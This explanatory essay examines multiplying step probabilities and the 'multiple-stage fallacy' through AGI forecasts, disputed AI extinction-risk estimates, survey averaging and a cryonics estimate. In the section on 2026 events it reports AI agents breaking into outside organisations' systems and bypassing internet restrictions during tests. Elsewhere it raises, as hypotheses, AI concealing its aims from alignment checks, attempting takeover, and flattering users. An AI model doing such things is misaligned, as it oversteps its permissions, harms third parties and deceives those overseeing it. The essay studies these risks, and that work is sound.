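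A test of the method should therefore compare the average forecast with how often the events happen, not count how many individual forecasts look too low. Shared errors can raise the average. If half the forecasters assign 30% to each of six steps and half assign 70%, their products average 5.9%, when the correct answer is 1.6%. The average will be too low only if forecasters make a systematic error, such as conditioning too little or giving likely steps middling probabilities.

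### Forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock advises forecasters to break hard questions into parts they can estimate, as he saw many of the best forecasters do. A short training course improved the accuracy of the project's volunteer forecasters by roughly 10%. But the course taught several techniques, including using past frequencies and averaging estimates, so its success doesn't show that multiplying steps works. Good forecasters also tend to treat a calculation as one estimate among several, and adjust it if it differs from the others.

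The Forecasting Research Institute has applied conditional trees to AI risk. It asks forecasters how much a nearer event would change their estimate of a distant catastrophe, and uses the answers to choose which events are worth forecasting. Each event has a "yes" and a "no" branch, so a tree can include routes to catastrophe that a single chain leaves out. The trees show which events would change forecasters' estimates the most, but nobody can yet check whether the estimates for the end of the century are accurate.

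Chains of conditional forecasts are hard to score even when the deadline is near. A forecast of what follows an event can't be checked if the event never occurs, so most of the later steps in a long chain can't be scored. If 1,000 six-step chains have a true probability of 50% at every step, only about 31 will reach the sixth step. By Carlsmith's numbers, there is only a 14% chance that his estimate for disempowerment will ever be testable. Tournaments that run for a year or two will therefore produce plenty of evidence about the first steps but little about the last ones, which require the most imagination to forecast.

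### Chains of measured rates in drug development

Drug companies test a new drug in three phases of human trials before asking a regulator to approve it. Roughly one drug in ten that enters the first phase wins approval, and analysts often calculate such figures by multiplying the success rates of the phases. Suppose, in round numbers, that 1,000 drugs enter phase 1, 600 go on to phase 2, 200 to phase 3 and 120 to the regulator, which approves 100. The product is

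(600/1,000) × (200/600) × (120/200) × (100/120) = 100/1,000

The numerator of each fraction cancels the denominator of the next, so the answer is 10% however strongly success in one phase depends on success in another. The phase 3 rate is calculated only from drugs that passed phase 2, so no one has to imagine that condition when estimating it. Splitting a phase in two can't lower the total. If 400 drugs remain halfway through phase 2, the analyst replaces 200/600 with 400/600 × 200/400, which is equal.

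Multiplying measured rates can still give a wrong estimate if the rates come from different groups of drugs. Suppose companies become less strict and let 900 of the 1,000 drugs through phase 1, but the extra 300 are weak and all fail in phase 2. The true approval rate is still 10%, but an analyst who multiplies the new phase 1 rate of 90% by the old rates for the later stages gets 15%. A company that thinks its own drug is unusually good also has to judge how far to depart from the average.

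The sales estimates that Kaufman cites in favour of multiplying work the same way. When a forecaster has to judge the probabilities instead, the later estimates may not assume that the earlier steps happened, and splitting a step may change the overall probability.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 through a chain of this second kind, although they used measurements where they could. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all human work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of any robots. They submitted the estimate to a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance at between about 10% and 45%. Both men described their forecasting records, and Sanders had won a top prize in a technology forecasting tournament.

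| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | What anyone can check by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress on tasks AI failed at in 2023 |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Whether AI picks up skills without years of practice |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Chip costs, but not how much computing is enough |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | Early models and their prices |
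| Industry makes enough chips and power | 46% | Construction, but not how much is enough |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Only that it hasn't yet |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Only that it hasn't yet |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | Only that it hasn't yet |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Only that they haven't yet |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | Only that they haven't yet |

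They described 0.4% as "a much lower number than we otherwise intuit", so multiplying did lower their estimate. But the lower number isn't necessarily less accurate. They think intuition underrates how many things have to go right, and the experiments on compound events partly support this.

Their paper also advises forecasters to avoid extreme confidence unless they have very strong arguments, such as laws of physics. None of the ten probabilities is extreme, but their product implies 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI won't arrive in time.

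They answered the charge that they had omitted routes partly with another stepwise estimate. In the main calculation, they assume that AI will run on ordinary transistors. They gave a 20% chance that someone invents a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that industry can produce it in time. These multiply to 0.3%. Someone who distrusts the main calculation has the same reason to distrust this one. But even if the true figure were 3%, the other steps would still have to happen, so the total would hardly change.

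The cost step has a more serious weakness. They estimated that running an AI with the computing power of a human brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour in 2023. They expected chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective, so meeting the cost target would also require AI that needs far less computing than a brain. They didn't know how much it would need, so they gave a 10% chance to each of ten ranges, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more.

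Giving each range an equal chance makes the estimate depend on where the list of ranges ends. Ruling out anything above 100 brains and dividing the probability equally among the seven remaining ranges would have raised the estimate for this step from 16% to 22%.

The cost step also affects the chip step. In about 94% of the cases where the paper's calculation brings the cost down far enough, AI needs no more than about a thousandth of a brain's computing. The 46% estimate for chips and power should therefore assume that AI is already economical. If 80% is more reasonable under that assumption, the total becomes 0.7%.

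### Scoring the steps in 2026

None of the ten steps has been settled, since the forecast runs to 2043. The five steps about derailment provide the least evidence so far. If the risks were spread evenly over the period, the paper's numbers would imply an 85% chance of no derailment by October 2026. The chance implied by the forecast should be higher, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the threats of war and regulation to grow as AGI came closer. The continued development of AI is therefore very weak evidence that they overestimated the risk of derailment.

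There is more evidence on the algorithm step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their argument partly on the slow progress of self-driving cars. They listed 31 predictions of when the cars would arrive, 27 of which had failed and four of which were still open. By 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a human driver in several American cities. This supports both sides, because engineers could handle the unusual situations that had held the technology back, but took well over a decade to do so. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had written that commercial success this decade would not be surprising.

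Progress in software has been much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, for a system to complete it half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates this length at a few minutes for GPT-4, a leading model when the forecast was published, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026. This is a reason to raise the forecast's 60% for algorithms. But the forecast's main criticism of GPT-4 was that it was unreliable, and a system that fails half of these tasks is still unreliable.

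The same progress bears on the learning step. People take 20 or 30 years to learn a skilled job, mostly by trying things one after another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human chef can. They thought AI might get round this by practising in simulations, studying large records of human work, or having many copies learn in parallel. Companies now train models in mathematics and programming on vast numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check. The models learn these skills in months, which suggests that the 40% estimate was too low for such work. This is weaker evidence about cooking, nursing or managing people, where checking an answer is slow and simulation is hard.

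The cost estimate also looks too pessimistic for programming. A thousandth of a brain's computing power, at the lower end of the paper's estimate, is about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2023, or $250 an hour at the price the paper assumed. Companies usually sell AI programming help for much less. If all valuable work needed no more than a thousandth of a brain, with the two lowest ranges equally likely, the paper's chip forecasts would make the cost step 73% likely. But programming may be unusually cheap, and nobody can measure what the full range of human work requires until AI can do it.

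The next table shows how the total responds to such changes. The new probabilities are illustrations, apart from the 73%.

| Change to the paper's numbers | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms certain | 0.7% |
| Fast learning certain | 1.0% |
| Running cost at 73% | 1.8% |
| Algorithms 90%, learning 80%, running cost 73% | 5.5% |
| The same, with robots and chips also at 80% | 12.7% |

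The first three steps all depend on how easily machines learn, so evidence that raises one should often raise the others. Correcting only one step leaves the total below 2%, which can make the conclusion look secure. The last row reaches the judges' range without giving any technical step more than 90%, although justifying 80% for robots would take much more than progress in programming.

The outcome in 2043 may not settle the argument about the overall probability. If transformative AGI has arrived by then, a judge who said 10% will have given that outcome 25 times the probability that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. If it hasn't, they will have given that outcome 99.6% and the judge 90%, which favours their estimate by a factor of only 1.1. The individual steps would then be more informative than the overall probability, because people could see which ones had failed and whether they did so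 for the reasons given in the paper.

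## The dispute over low estimates of 1.6% and 2.6%

Two people have used the stepwise method to reach figures below Carlsmith's 5%. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities and got 2.6%. In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow multiplied answers from a survey and got 1.6%. The argument over the 2.6% is mostly about whether the probabilities for later steps take the earlier steps into account. The problem with the 1.6% is how Froolow averaged the results.

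### Five safeguards that all have to fail

Bentham's Bulldog gave his estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In that book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog thinks several things could prevent this, and that all of them would have to fail for everyone to die.

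| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods also fail | 30% | 8.1% |
| Near-misses don't lead to a shutdown | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

By ordinary training he means roughly what companies do now, rewarding a model for behaviour people like. He thinks this has made current models friendly and will probably keep working. If it doesn't, he expects researchers to find something better, partly because they can test a model repeatedly, look inside it for signs of lying and get help from less dangerous AI systems. He originally gave the last step 70%, but raised it after learning that an AI model could probably run on a personal computer, which increased the total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

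The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. He gives about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. He doesn't find 2.6% reassuring, and compares it to the risk of being driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven.

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He agreed that people make this mistake, but said they also make the opposite one, forgetting to multiply the probabilities. He had conditioned every number on the failure of the earlier safeguards. He thought Silver's forecast was different, because a Trump who had passed three stages would very probably pass the rest, whereas researchers might well find better methods after ordinary training failed. He therefore thought it reasonable to doubt an argument with many disputed steps.

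This is a good argument against near-certainty, because anyone who is almost sure of the conclusion has to be almost sure of every step. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance, the total is 59%, and for the total to reach 95%, the steps have to average 99%. But the argument doesn't particularly support a figure as low as 2.6%, which comes from putting three of the steps at 40% or less.

### Harms's reply

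Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Bentham's Bulldog had made all three errors: conditioning too little, leaving out routes and giving middling probabilities. He warned that people can tell themselves they are conditioning on the earlier steps and still not update enough. Bentham's Bulldog does not seem to have published an answer, but he talked with Harms while Harms was writing his essay, and it includes some of Bentham's Bulldog's responses.

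Harms's clearest target was a remark about experts. Bentham's Bulldog had noticed that several people he respects give much higher estimates, from 10% to about a third, but he argued that taking "the outside view on each step" still leaves many steps uncertain and gives a total near his own.

Harms answered with the example of someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence for a century year by year. He knows nothing in particular about 2093, so he puts the chance of surviving that year at 99%, which sounds reasonable. A hundred such years give 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so he ends up with a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

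If humanity has survived from 2026 to 2093, it has probably solved the problem or avoided it, so its conditional probability of surviving another year should be well above 99%. Using 99% exaggerates the danger in this example because survival is the outcome that requires every step. Bentham's Bulldog used five steps instead of a hundred and argued for each of his numbers, so the example is a better objection to his remark about the outside view than to his estimate.

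The criticism that he chose middling probabilities does not fit his estimate well. Five steps at 50% each would give 3.1%, slightly above his total. Undoing the compression found in the marble experiment would raise his two high numbers but lower the three that are under 50%. Even if the first step were counted as certain, the total would fall to 1.5%, so if he compressed his beliefs in this way, he overstated the risk.

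Harms has a stronger case when he argues that Bentham's Bulldog omits some routes to catastrophe. He mentions misuse, which Bentham's Bulldog counts separately, and a gradual loss of human influence. He also describes a single power-hungry AI system that holds humanity hostage with a weapon, even though most other systems are aligned. Bentham's Bulldog gives an 82% chance that people build superintelligence and align it, by ordinary training or by better methods. If even 3% of those cases ended in a takeover by a rogue system, his total would almost double.

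Whether he left this out depends on which wording is used. In the review, ordinary training succeeds only if it produces a superintelligence that doesn't kill or disempower everyone, which seems to rule out a rogue takeover. But he also accepted a paraphrase by Harms in which the large majority of these AI systems are aligned, which doesn't cover the rest.

### Which steps fail together

Harms asked why ordinary training and better methods should be separate steps, since together they amount to a 91% chance that somebody aligns the AI. He also pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog used the same reasons twice. One reason Bentham's Bulldog gave for optimism about better methods is that researchers can direct an AI system's motives through reinforcement learning, but that step assumes such training has already failed.

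The obvious common cause is how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it is hard. Ordinary training fails 60% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy, or 30% overall. Better methods fail 75% of the time if it is hard and never if it is easy, also 30% overall. Once ordinary training has failed, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 40% to 80%, so better methods have a 60% chance of failing too. Using 60% instead of 30% for the third step doubles the total from 2.6% to 5.2%.

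Bentham's Bulldog says he had already made this adjustment. If so, he must think that better methods would fail well under 30% of the time when judged on their own, but he doesn't say that. The adjustment could also be smaller than in the example, because a visible failure of ordinary training might persuade companies to spend much more on alignment. Harms doubts that it would, because he thinks many company leaders are reckless and that companies in a race may not adopt a safer method if it puts them at any disadvantage.

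Other causes connect the later steps. An AI system that hides its aims well could defeat better methods and avoid any near-miss. Very fast progress would give researchers less time and governments fewer warnings.

The last step also involves double counting. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI might be unable to kill everyone partly because it would need to run experiments that people would notice. But this step assumes people have already failed to notice the danger or to stop it, so, as Harms points out, the AI could run its experiments in front of them. This objection doesn't affect the blogger's other reason, that there may be no cheap technology capable of killing everyone.

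Harms applied the same kind of multiplication to the chance that a shutdown saves humanity. For that to happen, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. He then quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% come to only about one in three. On those numbers, a shutdown fails 67% of the time instead of 40%.

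Harms's own estimate is also stepwise, and its steps share causes. For example, a disaster frightening enough to unite governments would also help them win and enforce a ban afterwards. So if 80% is right for each condition considered separately, one in three is too low for all of them together. A commenter on LessWrong also objected that the case for catastrophe is a chain, so breaking any one link would save humanity. One working safeguard would indeed be enough, but that safeguard can still depend on several things going right.

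The table shows what these objections do to the total if Bentham's Bulldog accepts them in full.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| AI certain to be able to disempower everyone | 3.2% |
| Shutdown fails 67% of the time | 4.4% |
| Better methods fail 60% of the time | 5.2% |
| All three of these changes | 10.9% |
| Every step after ordinary training certain | 27% |
| The same, and ordinary training fails 90% of the time | 81% |

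So the conditioning error could plausibly account for a factor of four, which would raise his estimate to about 10%, the figure given by the philosopher Toby Ord. But however badly he judged the last three steps, his total can't exceed 27%, because he gives only a 27% chance that people build superintelligence and ordinary training fails. To reach the pessimists' figures, he would have to give ordinary training a lower chance of success. He says Yudkowsky and Soares give it almost none.

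Harms argues that training on human approval teaches a model to tell people what they want to hear, and that current models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. A commenter objected that Harms was attacking one technique, whereas Bentham's Bulldog had used its name as shorthand for current methods in general. Harms added a note admitting that much of his section on this step may therefore not address Bentham's Bulldog's argument.

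Part of the gap also comes from the two sides answering different questions. The book's title is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so Harms objects to counting the chance that nobody builds it, or that a frightened world bans it, as evidence against the book. Without those two steps, Bentham's Bulldog's remaining numbers are 30%, 30% and 80%, which multiply to 7.2%. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5% in a world that builds superintelligence is overconfident or uninformed, but 7.2% is above that threshold.

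### Near-misses and the events of 2026

Bentham's Bulldog expects any AI system that could take over the world to have weaker predecessors with similar aims. One of them might try to take over and fail, kill many people, or try to seize power in a test that it mistook for the real world. He thinks people would then probably shut the technology down, as he says they did with nuclear power after Chernobyl. At one point he calls the chance of this about a coin flip, but his calculation uses 60%. With 50%, his total would be 3.2%.

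Harms replied that countries did not close all their nuclear plants after Chernobyl, and that some are building new ones. He thinks governments are more likely to respond to an AI disaster by closing civilian projects and racing each other with government projects. When he asked what the smallest incident that would be enough was, Bentham's Bulldog suggested the first murder or the first long-running criminal enterprise by an AI system.

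Nothing on that scale had happened by early October 2026, but there had been serious incidents. During tests, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing a new flagship model within a week of restarting. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

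The 40% in the shutdown step combines the chance that no clear near-miss happens with the chance that one happens and people fail to stop the technology. The incidents are good evidence about the first part, because AI systems caused visible harm well before they could take over the world, and people found out. Harms had never doubted that this would happen. He thinks the difficulty is getting enough people frightened enough to act in time.

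The evidence on the second part is mixed. Companies stopped valuable work without any law requiring it, which a complete cynic would not have predicted. But each pause covered only part of one company's work, and the summer pauses ended within weeks. A shutdown in Bentham's Bulldog's sense has to cover every developer and last until someone solves alignment. Short pauses are more relevant to the previous step, since they give researchers time to improve their methods.

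The lack of a worldwide ban doesn't show that 60% is too high. Suppose the world's governments are, as a group, equally likely to be strong or weak responders. If a dramatic near-miss leads to a lasting shutdown 80% of the time with strong responders and 40% of the time with weak ones, the overall chance is 60%. Suppose also that strong responders would have banned the technology after incidents like those of 2026 20% of the time, and weak responders 5% of the time. Seeing no ban then lowers the estimate only from 60% to 58%. A reader who thinks these incidents should already have been enough to bring about a ban will lower it further.

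Another reason for caution is that the 60% applies to a world where both ordinary training and better methods have failed. Nobody yet knows whether ours is such a world, and the incidents there might be much more frightening than those of 2026, or much better hidden.

### Froolow's 1.6%

Froolow's estimate was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation that wanted to know whether its own figures for AI risk were wrong. Froolow asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probabilities of steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert.

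Froolow multiplied the whole spread of answers rather than one number per step. A computer picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the method in 2018 to explain why nobody has seen any sign of aliens. About half of Froolow's results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The ordinary average, or mean, was 9.65%. The 1.6% is another average, the geometric mean of the odds. It is approximate because Froolow's computer could not calculate that mean exactly from 5,000 results.

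A smaller example shows why the two averages differ so much. Suppose there are three steps, and for each step, half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. Picking one answer at random for each step gives eight equally likely combinations.

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

Half of the combinations give less than 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds comes to 3.2%. The typical result is low because one low answer can make the product small, and high answers on the other steps can't make up for it, since no probability exceeds 100%. The arithmetic mean is higher, at 12.5%, because a single combination contributes almost three quarters of it.

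If there were eight planets, one for each combination, on average one would suffer a catastrophe. Someone who lived on one of them without knowing which should put the chance of catastrophe at one in eight, or 12.5%. The mean is therefore the probability of catastrophe, while the typical result is how dangerous most of the planets are.

Froolow's own results show the problem with using 1.6% as the probability. One commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the results put the risk above 35%. If the results represent worlds that people might be living in, those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability.

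Froolow defended the geometric mean of the odds as a sound way to combine forecasts from different people, and some tests of forecasting support that use. But Froolow only weakly preferred it, and cared more about the spread. If humanity probably lives in a low-risk world but may live in a very dangerous one, Froolow advised, it should prepare different plans for each and pay for research to find out which world it is in. This advice is good and doesn't depend on the 1.6% estimate.

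The shuffling causes a separate problem, because it combines one person's answer to the first question with another person's answer to the next. If an optimist gives 10% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99%, their overall probabilities are about one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If one of their answers is instead picked at random for each step, the mean drops below 3%. This is the same conditioning error as averaging Carlsmith's and Soares's numbers one step at a time.

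Froolow acknowledged that the method fails when answers are related and, in reply to a comment, recalculated the totals with each person's answers kept together instead of shuffled. The mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, although gaps in the survey data may explain some of the difference. The 17.3% figure is a fairer summary of what respondents believed than 1.6%, but it is no better as a measure of expert opinion, because the respondents came from forums where many people already worry about AI.

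Averaging also raises Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6%. He noted that even a small chance that a much higher estimate is right pulls a low estimate up. He asked himself whether he was really ten-to-one confident that the 20% given by Carl Shulman, a researcher he respects, was unreasonable. Odds of ten to one leave a 1 in 11 chance that Shulman is right. Averaging 2.6% and 20% with those weights gives 4.2%, without changing any of the five steps.

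## Whether the label can dismiss any argument

A fully general counterargument is an objection that can be raised against any conclusion of a given form, whatever its merits. "You only believe that because you're biased" is an example, because it works equally well against true and false beliefs. LessWrong's *fully general counterargument* warns that people can use such an argument to avoid updating on new evidence. *List of Fully General Counterarguments* says they can do this without realising it.

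Yudkowsky once told an acquaintance that skilled arguers are good at defending whatever they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a skilled arguer without pointing to a flaw in what he had said. Critics of the multiple-stage fallacy think its name encourages people to dismiss arguments in the same way.

### The counter-charge

The objection to the label is that Yudkowsky's definition covers any small probability reached by multiplying stages, even when the calculation is correct. A critic can also use the label without saying which stage has the wrong probability. If the label alone is enough to win the argument, people who think the outcome likely never have to defend their own premises. Someone could answer Carlsmith's 5% estimate with "multiple-stage fallacy" and never explain why alignment should be harder than he thinks.

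The label applies only to probabilities that people reach by multiplying, but among those it has no obvious limit. Soares even suspected that the fallacy had lowered his own 77%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* proposes an opposite label for cases where someone lists many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each. Someone could use the two labels to dismiss any low total reached by multiplying and any high total reached by adding.

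The objection that the label can dismiss any argument is weaker against Yudkowsky's full accusation than against the name alone, because he listed three errors that a critic can look for in a particular estimate. The objection therefore depends on whether critics do look for those errors, and Yudkowsky's own example is a good place to check.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) considered whether to pay about $300 a year for cryonics. He would have paid about $10,000 a year if revival were certain, so $300 was worth paying only if the chance of revival was at least 1 in 33. He listed 31 things that could go wrong, including relatives refusing to let the company freeze him and nobody wanting to run a simulation of his brain.

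Yudkowsky called this estimate egregious. He said that, at great length, it committed the conditioning error and omitted routes to catastrophe, and that it invited compression as much as possible. Kaufman can learn from this which errors to look for, but not where they are in the estimate.

In his 2016 reply, Kaufman addressed the accusations one at a time. He answered the one about conditioning by saying that the numbers were already conditional. For example, in *Cryonics Probabilties*, the spreadsheet where he collected estimates, he put the chance that all cryonics companies go out of business at 40%, and the chance that his own company does at 10%. A reader objected that one company's failure must be more likely than the failure of all of them. Kaufman replied that the 10% was the chance of his company failing given that the others hadn't all failed.

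He agreed that it is hard to update enough on imagined successes, and thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he had tried to update on them. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating him would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He also saw no omitted route likely enough to matter.

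Kaufman admitted to a version of the third error. His original list had four separate entries for "other" problems, which together gave him a 75% chance of failing for reasons he couldn't name and so cut his total to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. If the four were equally likely, each needed only about 29% to have this effect, which looks harmless on its own. A reader called Jim had pointed out the problem. Kaufman then moved most of that probability out of "other", since talking to people had made him more confident that the list was complete.

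Kaufman also denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, had set the 1 in 33 threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if his estimate had met it. He defended the method by citing the conversion funnels businesses use to estimate sales, though those rely on measured rates.

Kaufman made his numbers conditional, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a good reason to think he hadn't updated enough. His figures implied only about a 3% chance that getting him frozen and keeping him frozen would go well. If it did, that would probably be because of something like cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, which would also make nearly all the later obstacles less likely.

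We can test the size of this error by halving the chance of failure at each step for reviving him. In one version of the spreadsheet, this raises the product of those steps from about 7% to about 32%, making his overall estimate between four and five times as high. That is a serious correction, but his later total would still be far below 1 in 33.

### The step that mattered most

By December 2012 Kaufman had shortened the list to 24 questions. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (Kaufman, 2012) describes how he put them to five other people on a bus back from New York. Each person settled on an answer before hearing the others. They disagreed most about whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. The last column shows what each person's total would be if they were certain that these methods do.

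| Person | Chance of revival | Chance that the methods preserve too little | Chance of revival if they preserve enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| Jim | 20% | 35% | 31% |
| Mick | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| Julia | 4% | 60% | 11% |
| Ben | 2% | 33% | 3% |
| Kaufman | 0.07% | 95% | 1.3% |

A list of 24 possible failures doesn't force everyone to a tiny final probability. Kelly must have given each step about a 98% chance of going right, on average. Compression also can't explain Kaufman's 95%, which is close to the end of the scale. He had raised his estimate to that figure after reading a neuroscientist's comment that freezing distorts the connections between brain cells and irretrievably destroys information.

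In the comments on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Yudkowsky objected that the list looked like a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick", because splitting failure into more categories makes people think it more likely. He also argued that the neuroscientist had misunderstood what counts as death, since the damage is final only if nobody could work out the original brain from what remains, even in principle. Others argued that the neuroscientist had shown only that the damage would be hard to repair. One participant disagreed, and took the neuroscientist to mean that freezing destroys the information itself.

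The objection about death was far more useful than the one about unpacking. It identified the step with the lowest chance of success and gave a reason to raise that estimate. If Kaufman had fully accepted it, his total would have risen twentyfold, to about 1 in 75. That is still less than half the probability he needed to sign up, so the other steps mattered too.

Nobody yet knows whose estimate is best. *What is the probability of cryonics working?* reports that 436 people on the forecasting site Metaculus, who judged the whole question at once, put the chance of cryonics working at 5.8%. That is almost 90 times Kaufman's figure, but the same forecast was around 30% in 2021.

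### A method and mistakes in using it

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name encourages equivocation, because it could mean either that breaking an event into stages is itself a fallacy or that people often make certain mistakes when they do so. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had identified particular mistakes in Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination but had condemned Kaufman's merely for having many stages.

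Yudkowsky's post supports both readings. He lists the three errors, but he also writes that he has never used this style of reasoning and that readers shouldn't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often disagree about what defines a fallacy, so the ambiguity isn't unusual. But it matters here because one bad number can show that someone made a mistake without showing that the method is unsound.

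One participant replied that the unsupported attack on Kaufman was a separate problem from the name. Another person answered that the name makes such attacks easier, because a critic can point to an example and leave readers to assume it must be wrong. The first participant conceded the point.

### When a known bias is enough

The best defense of the charge is that people can reasonably distrust a method before they find the faulty step. If a kitchen scale always reads 10% too low, a cook can correct for it without knowing which part is worn. On this view, "multiple-stage fallacy" is a warning about the method, so Kaufman's critics don't need to examine all 31 steps.

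But the cook knows the scale is off because somebody weighed an object of known weight. The equivalent test here would compare a large set of stepwise forecasts with what happened, and nobody seems to have published one. If it showed that events given a 2% chance happen 10% of the time, a critic could raise the next 2% forecast to about 10% without finding a specific error in it.

The forecasts in the set would also have to resemble the one in dispute. If forecasters checked their conditional probabilities and looked for other routes to the outcome, and the events they put at 2% happened about 2% of the time, the errors of careless forecasters would be little reason to doubt them. Even a well-documented bias justifies only a correction of the size found. If events forecast at 2% happened 10% of the time, that would be a reason to raise a 2% estimate to 10%, but not to 90%.

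Experiments on updating give critics some reason for suspicion, since people often adjust too little for evidence they have only imagined. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky also thinks that people who have been warned about overconfidence can't tell whether they have corrected for it too much or too little. If so, Kaufman's precautions don't show that he adjusted by the right amount. But a forecaster who raises every probability after reading about the multiple-stage fallacy may also overcorrect.

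### Turning the charge against pessimists

Pessimists about AI use long lists too. In a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, argues with Simplicia, who isn't convinced. Doomimir says that AI systems that behave well while people can still correct them may behave differently once they are too powerful to correct. If two dozen things change at that point, he argues, people won't get all of them right on the first critical try.

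Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy, and Doomimir calls the question stupid without answering it. Survival here requires getting through every step, so the fallacy would make survival look less likely than it is. If the true chance of getting through all 24 changes is 90%, the chance of getting through each one, given the earlier ones, must average about 99.6%. Someone who finds that figure overconfident and uses 95% instead would put the chance of survival at 29%.

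Simplicia compares his argument to a proof that nobody could build an AI image generator. The system would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, and which colours and compositions people enjoy, and nobody could solve all those problems separately on the first attempt. Image generators exist anyway because the problems weren't independent, and a system that learns well from pictures can make progress on all of them together.

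The same could be true of alignment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that good behaviour carries over well to new conditions. If it does, each of the 24 changes has a 99.5% chance of going safely, and if it doesn't, each has an 80% chance. The overall chance for any one change is then just under 90%, and multiplying 24 of those together gives about 7%. The correct chance that all 24 go safely is about 45%, nearly all of it from the case where good behaviour carries over. Doomimir can still argue that 50% is much too high, but that is an argument about how AI systems generalise, and the number of changes hardly matters to it.

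A commenter pointed out that the comparison is weak because nobody got image generation right on the first try. Early systems produced bizarre pictures, and developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does little harm. Another commenter described how past success can mislead. If a team keeps fixing problems only after they appear, that is evidence that it won't prevent the next one, while a team that has repeatedly prevented problems deserves more trust. So a critic of Doomimir can't assume that getting through the early steps makes the later ones safer.

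Doomimir also has an argument that depends less on multiplying probabilities. He supposes that people foresee and prepare for only three quarters of the 24 changes, which leaves six that nobody foresaw. If an unforeseen change is usually fatal, six are enough to cause a catastrophe, however well people handle the other 18. Simplicia would have to show that most unforeseen changes are harmless, or that a general solution covers them.

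The list may also omit a route to survival. If people's defences improve as quickly as AI systems do, misaligned systems may never become powerful enough to kill everyone, and humanity could survive without solving all 24 problems. The commenter who raised this possibility thought such defences might well be infeasible, but anyone who claims that all 24 problems must be solved has to give a reason for ruling out such defences.

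### Lightning, a shark and a lottery win

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith used the prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying probabilities is plainly the right way to estimate how likely this is. The prediction also fits Yudkowsky's definition of the multiple-stage fallacy, so it would be a mistake to call the tiny answer a fallacy on that ground.

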